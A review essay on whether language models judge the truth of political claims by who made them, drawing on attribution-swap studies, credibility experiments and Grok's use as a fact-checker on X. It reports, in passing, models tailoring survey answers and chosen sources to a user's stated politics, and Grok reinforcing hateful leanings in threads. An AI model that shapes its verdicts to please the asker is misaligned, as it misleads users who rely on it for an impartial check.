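Jeoung and colleagues attribute this to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a group by what sets it apart from another, even if few of its members fit the description. Part of the gap may have less damning explanations. The survey data cover 1948 to 2020, so a model that described the parties as they are now would look extreme beside an average over several decades. The models also had to place the party, and its politicians may hold stronger views than its voters.

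The researchers then tried three prompts that might reduce the exaggeration. The first explained the heuristic before asking the question. The second showed the model its first answer along with the explanation, and asked for a revision. The third only asked for reasons. To score the results, they found the answer most distinctive of a party and calculated how many times as often the model gave it for that party as for the other. They then divided that ratio by the share of the party's real supporters who chose the answer. If a model gave an answer 20 times as often for Republicans as for Democrats, and 20 percent of Republicans chose it, the score would be 100.

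GPT-4's score on the survey questions fell from 115 to 27 with the explanation, 33 with a request for reasons and 25 with a revision. The newer Llama 3 8B started at 11, and the explanation raised its score to 17. So the warnings worked best on the models that exaggerated most. Jeoung and colleagues did not test the warnings on the LIAR claims. A model can exaggerate what Republicans believe without exaggerating how often they are wrong, so a warning that corrects the first error might not improve a fact-check.

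### Could a name help the model recall the fact-check?

The LIAR test used only the real speakers' names. If a model receives Nancy Pelosi's sentence about "everybody" with her name attached, the name may help it recall PolitiFact's article from its training text. The verdict could then change even if the model didn't rely on Pelosi's party or reputation.

GPT-4's results fit this explanation. Naming the speaker raised its discernment among Democrats' claims from about 31 points to 36, and among Republicans' from 29 to 42. A rule based only on the speaker's party could not improve discernment among claims from the same party. But a name can also identify the state in a claim such as "My state ranks first", or let the model use the politician's reputation for accuracy, and the experiment cannot separate these effects from recall.

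More recent work also suggests that names prompt a model to draw on its memory. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, asked Qwen3-14B, a Chinese open model, to judge 2,554 claims from its own knowledge, then replaced the names in the claims with placeholders. The share of true claims it accepted fell from 42 to 13 percent. Overall accuracy fell only from 71 to 68 percent, because the model now rejected nearly everything and most of the claims were false. Some of the drop has nothing to do with recall, because removing names can make a claim impossible to check, as happened to one that lost both "Russia" and "COVID-19". But an older model that could not have learned the outcomes moved in the opposite direction, which suggests that memory explains at least part of the drop.

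Newer models have the same tendency. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna had to label people using only the text provided. In 17 percent of cases, it gave an occupation that the text did not support, but it never did so once the researchers masked the names.

Recall is far from perfect, though. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) told models the source of every PolitiFact claim and asked for one of the six ratings. Standard models without web search scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on F1, where 1 is perfect, even though PolitiFact's verdicts had been online for years. A model might still recall that PolitiFact had debunked a claim but not whether the rating was False or Mostly False.

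Testing models on claims made after their training reduces the problem. In *RealFactBench* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o was 70 percent accurate on claims from before 2024 and 49 percent accurate on newer ones, although the newer claims may also have been harder. Recent claims can still overlap with what a model learned in training, because politicians repeat themselves. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), He, Cheng and colleagues had six models write fact-checks from memory for 901 claims published in late 2025, then compared the evidence in them with the evidence in professional fact-checkers' articles. Depending on the model and the measure of similarity, 17 to 29 percent of newly published claims looked as if the model might already know enough to check them.

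### What do attribution swaps with newer models show?

Swapping the speaker removes part of the confound, since a false attribution cannot lead a model to the right article. The model may still recognise the claim itself, and if it recalls the verdict, it does not need information about the speaker. The swap then understates how much the speaker matters.

In the closest test on current systems, *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) attached PolitiFact claims to invented social media accounts and varied the owner's job, for example from line cook to accountant. In October 2026 they sent 800 claims to seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None rated claims as more likely to be false when the owner had a lower-status job. The only difference that remained statistically significant after correcting for testing seven models was in Claude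 Haiku 4.5, which rated claims from these owners 0.6 points less likely to be false on a scale from 0 to 100.

The account holder's record had more influence. A note that two earlier posts had been false raised the rating by 1.3 to 7 points in the six models that used this scale. But the one-word verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed. Under Bayes' rule, a checker who already has good evidence should also change its verdict very little in response to the speaker's record.

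AlDahoul and Zaki also examined open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, one of them, OLMo 2 32B, was slightly more likely to judge a statement true if the speaker had a lower-status job. Afterwards, it was slightly less likely to do so, though the change was smaller than one percentage point. The model represented the job equally clearly throughout, but training linked lower-status jobs to falsehood instead of truth. Of two models built from the same version of Llama 3.1, only the one trained with a public recipe called Tülu 3, and not the one trained by Meta, developed a similar bias against speakers in lower-status jobs.

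In a secondary analysis, AlDahoul and Zaki swapped party labels on 552 politically neutral claims, testing only open models. Training made two Llama-based models more doubtful of accounts labelled "Proud Republican" relative to those labelled "Proud Democrat", and had the opposite effect on OLMo 2. The largest shift was about 2.5 percentage points. These figures measure how much training changed the gap between the labels, not the size of the gap afterwards. Party should also matter least on neutral claims. AlDahoul and Zaki also cite a software repository by Zhanar Lamasheva, created in October 2026, that swaps party labels on LIAR claims, but they give no results from it.

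When a test swaps the speaker's gender and a model's verdict changes, the swap may not be the cause. *Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) tested six models on 8,243 LIAR claims, varying the speaker's gender through job titles such as "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman". Between 6.5 and 23.6 percent of verdicts changed with the speaker's gender, depending on the model. But the models' answers involve some randomness, and the paper does not report how often verdicts changed when the prompt stayed the same. A model that calls a claim true 80 percent of the time will give different verdicts in 32 percent of repeated pairs, even when the speaker is the same.

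The net difference is a better measure, since random changes in verdict cancel out. Between men and women, it was at most 2.3 percentage points, and 0.3 for GPT-4.1 Mini, the only commercial model tested. Some claims were also unsuitable for a swap, such as "For the past year, I was censored and muzzled."

Other recent experiments that swap the source of a statement measure support for a politician's message (*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, 2026), agreement (*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, 2025) or the strength of an argument (work described in Loi's *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, 2026), rather than truth. No published experiment appears to keep a checkable claim fixed, change the politician's office or the venue, and record a current model's verdict.

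### Which experiment would settle the question?

Researchers would start with recent claims that either party might make, leave out any with "I" or "we", and use the method of He and colleagues to remove those a model could check from memory. Each model would then judge every claim in several versions:

- with no speaker
- with an invented Democratic senator
- with an invented Republican senator
- with an invented town councillor from each party
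- with the real speaker

A difference in verdicts between the two senators would show the effect of party, and a difference between senator and councillor would show the effect of office. To test the effect of setting, the prompts would place the same senator's claim at a convention, in a debate and in a radio interview. Repeating identical prompts would show how much verdicts vary by chance. The prompt should include separate questions about whether the claim is accurate and whether the quotation is genuine.

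Naming the real speaker would help to show whether a model is recalling fact-checks or relying on the politician's reputation. If a famous name helps the model tell true claims from false ones only when the claims are old, the model is probably recalling fact-checks. If the name also makes the model more or less likely to accept new claims, whether they are true or false, the model is judging them by the politician's reputation.

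## Do language models favour the same sources as people do?

No published study appears to have directly compared how people and language models judge the truth of the same checkable claims when the speakers' names are swapped. The closest evidence comes from two experiments on Austrian politics, which tested how people and models judge a statement's stance, meaning the position it takes.

In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) asked ten people to label 200 statements from election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. They removed the real party names, then inserted one at random or left the statement without one. One person might see "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" attributed to the Greens, while another might see it attributed to the far-right Freedom Party.

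Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Each model labelled every statement with each of the four party names and with no party name. The table, converted from the paper's estimates, shows how much each party's name multiplied the odds of a more positive label, so 1 means no effect.

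| Party named | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | 0.45 | 0.06 |

People's judgements changed reliably only when the speaker was from the Greens or the Freedom Party, while the models' judgements also changed for the two centrist parties. For the People's Party, though, the difference between people and models is small enough that it could be due to chance.

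*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that naming the Greens made people 22 percentage points more likely to label a statement positive, and models about 46 points more likely. The 46-point figure is for a borderline statement, which the models would call neutral about three-quarters of the time if no party were named. Averaged over all the statements, the effect on the models was only 14 points, because a sentence that plainly welcomes immigrants gets a positive label whoever says it.

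Consistency may also explain some of the contrast between models and people. A model labels a statement in nearly the same way each time, so adding a party name can change all its answers at once. Ten people will disagree about a borderline statement even without a party name. When the Social Democrats' name appeared, GPT-4o changed 18 percent of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative, whereas people's labels moved in both directions about equally. But each person saw a statement only once, so many of the changes in people's labels were probably disagreements between two people.

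Both the people and the models may have been right to use the speaker's party to judge stance. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" could mean helping them or deporting them, and the speaker's party is good evidence of which. Party is much weaker evidence of whether insurance premiums will fall, so a large effect on judgements of stance doesn't imply a large effect on judgements of truth.

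The models' labels also seem to have depended on what the parties stand for rather than on how much anyone likes them. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers added party names to 200 statements on mostly less divisive subjects, they found no systematic difference between the parties. But on immigration, party names affected the labels even with instructions to ignore them.

### Do models react to the source or to a mismatch?

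Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short texts on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated how much it agreed with every text, from 0 to 100 percent, under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The conditions included giving no author and attributing the text to "a person" or "a person from China".

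When no author was given, the models' average agreement was above 90 percent, whichever model had written the texts. They evidently judged the texts similarly, though this may be partly because models tend to write moderate texts that other models can easily accept.

Attributing the same texts to a person from China lowered the models' agreement with them. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper, reports a drop of 6.2 points for DeepSeek across all topics. On international relations, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24.4 points, Grok 2's by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's fell by 4.5, but this drop was not statistically reliable. Although DeepSeek is a Chinese company, its model did not favour people from China as voters favour their own party's politicians.

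A general bias against Chinese authors does not fit the details either. DeepSeek reported 85 percent agreement with a text supporting Taiwan's independence when the author was "a person" and 0 percent when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese author should support Beijing's position. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a text in favour of universal public health care fell from 95 percent to 0 percent when the author was "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the text did not match the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with texts attributed to Chinese authors.

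Germani and Spitale conclude that the models treat people as likely to share their government's views and mark down a text that departs from those views. Loi interprets the Taiwan example in the same way and describes a later test in which newer models rated the strength of political arguments from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about AI and national security 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. A civil-rights argument got 0.74 under CODEPINK's name and 0.72 under the College Republicans'. A general preference for Republicans should have raised the College Republicans' score on both arguments. However, every argument in the test had a named source, so the gap on the national security argument could reflect a penalty for CODEPINK, a bonus for the College Republicans, or both.

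People often react to a mismatch between speaker and claim in the opposite way. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* found that political sources were more persuasive when their claims went against their own leaning. That is sensible if speaking out is risky. The risk a Chinese citizen takes by publicly supporting Taiwan's independence is a reason to think the view is sincere, and no reason to think the argument is worse.

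Models sometimes reason this way too. In one of Loi's exploratory runs, Claude Sonnet 4 raised its rating of an argument for reforming Germany's limit on government debt from 0.65 to 0.75 when the speaker was Christian Lindner, who is known for strict budgets. It explained that his change of mind made the case more credible. But it lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the speaker was Saskia Esken of the Social Democrats, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. It did not explain when an unexpected position should count as an admission against the speaker's interests and when it should raise doubt.

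### Which kinds of source do models believe?

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether language models favour institutions over individuals. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables that differed on one fact, such as an invented person's date of birth, and asked which answer was right. The 7,440 pairs involved only fictional people, places and organisations, so the models could not rely on memory. The sources were invented government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media accounts.

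The researchers measured a preference by comparing a model's probability of choosing an answer with and without the sources. If a model gives the government's answer a probability of 50 percent without sources and 60 percent with them, the preference is 10 percentage points.

Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. All 13 preferred a fact with a source to one without.

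This ranking may be reasonable. The government source for a person's details might be a civil registry, which has better records of birthdays than a stranger does. The ranking is also weak evidence of how models treat politicians, because a senator is an individual officeholder, not an institution that keeps records. *Whose Facts Win?* did not run the test on people, so it cannot show whether they would give institutions the same advantage.

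Repetition reversed the models' ranking of sources. When a table from a social media account appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's table, and the average preference shifted by about 30 points. The shift was 34 points when the table was repeated under a second account's name, but only 6 points when the table appeared once with both accounts' names above it.

This is the reverse of what Bayes' rule implies. Two accounts that agree independently are better evidence than one, however many times their table appears, while repeating a single account adds no evidence. People make a similar mistake. In research that Schuster and colleagues cite, people judged a statement more accurate after a single repetition, and repetition could outweigh the source's credibility.

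The models resembled people less closely on other cues. Earlier studies had found that people consider men and holders of academic titles more credible. Most of the models slightly preferred sources with titles, but they also slightly preferred women. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one kind of source as more credible when asked directly, but favoured the other when it had to choose between their facts.

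### What happens when a model plays a partisan?

People favour sources on their own side, but a language model has no party unless someone gives it one. In *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025) assigned identities to GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They first repeated a 1960s experiment in which people talked to four strangers, two of whom agreed with them, and then chose two for coffee or as future colleagues. Random choice would select the two who agreed one time in six. People chose them 20 to 40 percent of the time for coffee and about 60 percent of the time as colleagues, while the models chose them 66 to 93 percent of the time on average.

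The researchers then tested whether politics could outweigh accuracy. Each model first saw how often four sources shared its assigned politics and how often they were right about a meaningless pattern in sentences. Later it had to choose whose answer to see. When the choice was between a political ally who was right half the time and an opponent who was right 80 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 chose the ally in 72 percent of cases, Qwen 2.5 in 83 percent and Llama 3 in 89 percent. People had made the same mistake in an earlier version of this experiment.

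The design may exaggerate how much the models favour sources who share their politics. Those sources agreed with the model 80 percent of the time, while political opponents did so only 20 percent of the time. That difference is much easier to notice in a short series of trials than the difference between 80 and 50 percent accuracy.

In a third test, groups of four models discussed whether political claims, some from the LIAR dataset, were true. When all four played members of the same party, they were less accurate after the discussion than before. Mixed groups finished 7 to 17 percentage points more accurate than single-party ones. But the instructions assigned each model the role of a Democrat or a Republican, so the results show only that these older models can imitate partisan loyalty, perhaps in exaggerated form. A model without an assigned party might not favour one side's politicians.

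### Can expectations about a party override the text?

A document given to a model may contradict the position the model would otherwise attribute to a party. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where parties stood on issues in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. The models received short passages based on the parties' own explanations of their positions. Other language models scored the answers for accuracy, neutrality and an appropriate level of certainty.

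With a clear passage, the average score for the German election was 97 percent. The researchers replaced the passage with the position of the party's most distant rival but kept the original party's name. The score changed by no more than one point, so the models generally reported the position in the text, even when it contradicted what they had probably learned about the party. Expectations affected the style more than the content, since the models toned down a party's strong language more often when it was out of character for that party.

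The models' expectations mattered more when the evidence was poor. The score was 86 percent when the relevant passage was missing, 85 percent when it was vague and 80 percent when two passages conflicted. When the passage was missing, GPT-5.4 declined to answer. Claude and Qwen usually reported that they had no evidence but often answered anyway. Of these answers from memory, 93 percent of Claude's and 79 percent of Qwen's matched the party's real position.

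Replacing the names with labels such as "Party A" slightly improved the scores for most parties when the evidence was vague, which suggests that the names had some influence. Peters and colleagues inferred the role of expectations from the models' answers and did not measure it inside the models. Still, the pattern is correct under Bayes' rule and matches what Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer saw in people, who seemed to rely on party most when a statement was ambiguous. The models answered too confidently, however, when they had little information except the name.

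### Is "inherited" the right word?

Classifiers trained on PolitiFact's ratings learn the gap between the parties directly from human verdicts. A language model's preference for some sources could come from the text it learned from, from later training on people's ratings of its answers, or from accurate knowledge of how sources differ. Only the first two would pass human bias on to the model, and even then the model's bias could differ from people's.

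The most obvious possible cause is the training text. A model learns which words tend to occur together, so if articles often mention the Freedom Party alongside limits on immigration, the model learns to associate the party's name with that position. Vallejo Vera and Driggers favour this explanation but acknowledge that researchers cannot inspect enough of the training data to confirm it.

Better evidence comes from Spain. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, played 791 invented citizens and judged 1,075 posts by three party leaders. Each post appeared with no name and under each leader's name. On a scale from −1 to 1, naming Pedro Sánchez or Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered support for a post by 0.10, and naming Santiago Abascal, who leads the radical right, lowered it by 0.19. The left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning groups of invented citizens each ranked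 the leaders in the same order as the matching group of real Spaniards did, on average, in 48 opinion surveys from 2022 to 2026.

The match was closest for surveys from before June 2024, when the model's knowledge ends, and it weakened among right-wing respondents from 2025. The model had apparently learned how Spaniards felt about their leaders in a particular period, most likely from text written in those years. However, the researchers compared only the order in which people and the model ranked the leaders, not how strongly they favoured or disfavoured them.

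Other evidence for this route is less specific. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models have strong preferences among sources, and that these preferences are similar across models. Learning from much the same text could explain the similarity, but so could the similar methods developers use to turn models into assistants. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in Llama 3.1 8B that distinguishes Republican from Democratic tweets by members of Congress. Changing this pattern altered what the model wrote. Tam studied the finished assistant, so the pattern could have formed either when the model first learned from text or when it was turned into an assistant.

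Developers usually train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. The best evidence that assistant training matters comes from AlDahoul and Zaki, who found that it shifted the effect of party labels in different directions in different models. This would not happen if models simply absorbed the bias from text. But assistant training involves more than human ratings, so people's opinions may not be the cause. Germani and Spitale cite research on reward models, the programs that score answers during training, in which some leaned left even when they were trained on verified true statements instead of people's preferences.

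Human ratings could also teach a model to please whoever is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), models answered opinion-survey questions. When the person asking claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 85 to 93 percent of the questions, about the same as when the person didn't mention their politics. When the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent.

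The same thing can happen with sources. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) reports a test in which six models, including GPT-6 Astra, had a stored note about the user's politics. When the note identified the user as a Republican, the first three sources in the models' answers shifted to the right. The average shift was about the same as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A note identifying the user as a Democrat made little difference. Unlike people, who tend to trust sources that suit their own politics, these models chose sources that suited the user's. Neither study shows that human ratings caused this, but both are a reason to keep the user's politics out of any test of how models treat speakers.

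Some apparent bias may be accurate knowledge. The Austrian parties do differ on immigration in the same direction as the models' labels, and Claude, answering from memory, was nearly always right about where a German party stood. Someone who had read only the manifestos would form the same expectations without picking up anyone's prejudices.

A party's positions do not show how often its politicians tell the truth. Researchers have no reliable base rates of truthfulness for each party, so they cannot check whether the difference is accurate when a model rates one party's politicians as more credible than another's.

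An experiment with invented politicians could avoid this problem. Researchers would train a small model on articles about two of them, one accurate but unpopular and the other popular but often wrong, and then ask it to judge new claims by each. They could tell whether the model had learned people's opinions of the politicians or the politicians' records of accuracy by seeing whose claims it rated as true more often. Repeating the test after training the model on human ratings would show how much that training changed its judgements.

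## How do AI fact-checkers in public use treat partisan claims?

Language models already check political claims in public, most visibly on X. Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions there through its own account, and so does Perplexity, an AI search engine. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. Most of these posts do not ask for a fact-check. Estimates of the share that do vary with the method and period, from 7.6 percent in a study that covered both bots to 17.8 percent in *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) and 21.7 percent in *Grok in the Wild*.

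### What can Grok see when someone asks whether a post is true?

A user who doubts a post replies to it with a message such as "@grok is this true?", and Grok answers publicly in the same thread. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026 and found a median wait of 59 seconds. Few other people see the answer. Half of the replies that Mei and colleagues followed had 20 views or fewer after two days.

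According to X's help page, Grok decides for each question whether to search the web and public posts. Grok 4's standing instructions, reprinted in *Don't Change My View* (2025), list analysing individual users' profiles and posts among its abilities. A profile can include a party slogan, a job title or years of earlier claims, so Grok can in principle draw on more speaker cues than participants in most attribution swaps. It may not look up a post's author every time, but Mei and colleagues found that it sometimes acts as a "platform insider", giving detailed information about X and its users.

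X may also share the asker's public profile, posts and interests with xAI to personalise Grok's answers. A verdict could therefore lean towards the asker's politics, as well as for or against the author's.

The thread around a post is a kind of setting, and in July 2025 it affected Grok's answers. xAI had told the bot to reflect a post's tone and context in its reply. Willison (2025) reports that the company later identified this instruction and two others as the cause of a series of offensive answers, in which Grok had reinforced leanings, including hate speech, already present in the same thread. xAI's account concerns opinions more than verdicts, but it shows that a model's answer about a post can depend on the rest of the thread.

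Readers often cannot tell what evidence a verdict is based on. In Wack and Warren's data, 30.4 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 percent offered no support.

### Who asks, and about whom?

The largest study of these requests appeared in February 2026, when Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity from February to September 2025. By September 2026 the study had two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*, and several of its figures had changed. The later figures here come from Wack and Warren's account of it:

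| | February version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that professionals also rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a professional | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Professionals' agreement with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In February, Grok's replies on X agreed with professionals significantly less often than the professionals agreed with one another. In September, the difference for Grok-3 was only 1.4 points, which chance could easily produce with 188 posts. However, more than half of the narrowing came from the professionals agreeing with one another less often. When professionals disagree this often, a checker can match them fairly well and still make many mistakes. An overall agreement rate also doesn't show whether those mistakes favour one party.

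Grok and Perplexity attract different users. Rand reported in posts about the February version that Republicans were 59 percent more likely than Democrats to use Grok, while Democrats were 16 percent more likely to use Perplexity. But people in both parties were more likely to question Republicans' posts, and overall Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to have their posts questioned. Both bots also rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often.

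### Do the bots' verdicts depend on the author's party?

The comparison of ratings does not control for the posts' accuracy, so the difference has the same possible causes as the party gap in PolitiFact's ratings. Republicans' posts may be less accurate, users may choose worse ones to question, or the bots may judge them more harshly.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that the bots rated a smaller share of the questioned Republican posts accurate than of the questioned Democratic posts. This is unlikely to be because people question Republicans' posts on weaker suspicion, since a larger share of those posts should then be accurate. The same pattern would appear if users questioned only the most outlandish Republican posts, or if the bots judged Republicans' posts more harshly.

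A pro-Republican bias in Grok is also unlikely to explain these results, because it should have made Republicans' posts look better. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, is a prominent figure on the right and its users lean that way, but its sources may push its verdicts in another direction. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) notes that the bot still relies on Wikipedia and Reuters, both of which Musk has disparaged. Community Notes also flag more posts by Republicans as misleading. This agreement with Grok's verdicts makes it more plausible that the parties' posts really differ in accuracy, but all of these results depend on which posts people chose to question.

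To separate accuracy from harshness, researchers could take the posts that professionals rated accurate and check whether Grok rejected a larger share of those by Republicans. A sample of 188 posts is too small for that test. If 100 of the posts were accurate, half from each party, and Grok wrongly rejected about a quarter, chance alone would typically move the gap between the parties by nearly nine percentage points. An attribution swap would test for harshness more directly. Researchers could post the same claim from accounts with different profiles and ask Grok about each, as AlDahoul and Zaki did with other models and invented accounts.

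Public use also changes the mix of true and false claims being checked. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok called 51.4 percent of the questioned posts true, counting only those it called either true or false. Lee and colleagues found that PolitiFact rated about 11 percent of claims True or Mostly True. Perplexity's model, judging a sample of the posts Grok had judged, agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones, so the even split does not seem to be specific to Grok.

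A checker would reach very different conclusions from the same evidence depending on which of the two shares they started from. If the evidence is three times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, a checker who starts from PolitiFact's 11 percent ends at a 27 percent probability that the claim is true, and one who starts from 51 percent ends at 76 percent. A system trained on published fact-checks may therefore be too suspicious of the posts that ordinary users ask about, whichever party the posts come from.

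### What do reasoning, search and existing fact-checks add?

Better evidence should reduce the effect of the speaker's name on a model's verdict. DeVerna and colleagues compared three additions that might improve models' verdicts, testing 15 models from early 2025 or before on claims from PolitiFact's archive. Every prompt named whoever had made the claim, so the test cannot show how much the name affected the verdict.

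Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did hardly better than standard models. This is unsurprising, since a model that lacks the Congressional Budget Office's figures on premiums cannot produce them by reasoning for longer.

Web search helped more, but not for every model. DeVerna and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4o's F1 score by 0.50, while Google's Gemini models did poorly with search and rarely cited any pages. The OpenAI models with search cited pages in 59 to 72 percent of their answers. They often linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim, so some of the improvement came from finding the published answer.

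The third addition was a curated set of fact-checks. DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise 24,451 PolitiFact articles, attached PolitiFact's verdict to each summary, and stored them in a database. For each claim, a program searched the database using the speaker's name and the statement, then gave the model the three, six or nine closest summaries. The three closest summaries included the correct one 96 percent of the time. Scores rose by 233 percent on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90 with nine summaries.

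These scores mostly measure how well a model looks up an answer, because the summary contains the verdict. The database would be less useful for a claim that nobody has checked, but politicians repeat themselves often enough to make it valuable in practice. A system that reproduces PolitiFact's verdicts so closely would also reproduce any party bias in them. Using the speaker's name is legitimate here because it helps the program find the right article without serving as evidence for or against the claim.

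### Can a model skew its own search?

What a model expects to find can affect which evidence it retrieves. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a system called HerO, which works in four steps:

1. A language model writes an imaginary fact-check of the claim.
2. A program retrieves real documents that resemble it.
3. The model writes questions that those documents can answer.
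4. The model reaches a verdict from the questions and answers.

Bakke and Heggelund asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write three versions of the imaginary fact-check for each of 500 claims: one supporting the claim, one refuting it and one balanced. One claim was that Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The supporting version cited a 2008 biography of Jobs by Walter Isaacson, which actually came out in 2011. The imaginary fact-checks do not have to be accurate, because the system uses them only as search terms.

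The system retrieved considerably different evidence depending on whether the imaginary fact-check supported or refuted the claim. Only about 42 percent of all the documents retrieved with either version were retrieved with both. Llama also sometimes refused to write the supporting version for a claim it treated as false. The system then had less help finding supporting evidence, which Bakke and Heggelund describe as a built-in negative bias.

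Even so, the final verdicts stayed much the same under all three instructions. The documents probably overlapped enough, or the model weighed them well enough, to make up for a slanted search. Bakke and Heggelund did not sort the claims by party. Uneven refusals would become partisan bias if a model refused to look for support for one party's claims more often than for equally plausible claims from the other. Researchers could measure this by counting refusals for claims that differ only in the speaker's party.

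### Do chatbots repeat more falsehoods from one side?

In August 2026 Just Facts, an American research institute with a conservative and libertarian outlook, reported a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude. Most of the chatbots repeated more falsehoods associated with the left than with the right, while Grok did the reverse. The text in Issues & Insights (2026) includes an endorsement from the economist Henrique Schneider, who wrote that "the left-wing bias of most large language models is real".

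How well a test of repeated falsehoods reveals a chatbot's partisan bias depends on how comparable the falsehoods from each side are. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot repeats 5 percent of well-known falsehoods and 40 percent of subtle ones, whichever side they suit. A tester picks 20 falsehoods from each side, and ten of the left's are subtle but only two of the right's are. On average, the chatbot will repeat 4.5 of the left's falsehoods and 1.7 of the right's, although it treats the sides identically. Who sets the answer key also matters, because some disputed statements count as false only on a particular reading.

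The contrast between Grok and the other three chatbots is more informative. All four faced the same test, so an unbalanced set of questions cannot easily explain why Grok leaned the other way. The result is reasonable evidence that the chatbots differ from one another, but it does not show where neutrality lies between them. It also concerns the political content of falsehoods, not who said them. A chatbot that repeats a left-wing falsehood could do so just as readily if the claim were attributed to a Republican.

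DeVerna and colleagues found that search-enabled models linked mostly to outlets with high reliability ratings, but that these sources leaned left, even after the researchers removed PolitiFact. They measured a site's leaning by who shared its links on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, on a scale from −1 if only Democrats shared it to +1 if only Republicans did. The scores describe an outlet's audience and do not show that its reporting is slanted, but they help explain why a Republican might distrust an answer that cites left-leaning outlets.

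In September 2026, an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots cited partisan sites without telling users that the sites were partisan. The chatbots failed to use, or at least to pass on, information about the source that users needed, whereas most errors in this field come from giving a source too much weight.

An example with invented figures shows why the omission matters. A partisan site prints 90 percent of the true claims that help its party and 80 percent of the false ones, while a careful newspaper prints 60 percent of the true claims it receives and 10 percent of the false ones. If a claim is equally likely to be true or false, its publication by the partisan site raises the probability that it is true to only 53 percent, while publication by the newspaper raises it to 86 percent. A user who sees two similar links cannot tell these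 cases apart. Schuster and colleagues showed that models can rank kinds of source when the labels are explicit, but partisan sites rarely label themselves as partisan.

For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims then in the news, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28 percent of the time. This shows that chatbots spread misinformation, but NewsGuard's audits are not designed to compare the parties, and ten claims are too few to show which party's misinformation chatbots spread more.

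### Do people trust an AI checker that shares their politics?

People may judge a chatbot's verdict by their opinion of the chatbot. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) point out that social media companies have moved from human fact-checkers to conversational language models on their platforms. Their experiments deal with fact-checks from models that share a person's politics and from models that do not.

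*@Grok Is This True?* reports a survey experiment in which 1,592 Americans saw fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity. The fact-checks moved participants' beliefs towards the verdict about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they learned that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they learned that it came from Perplexity.

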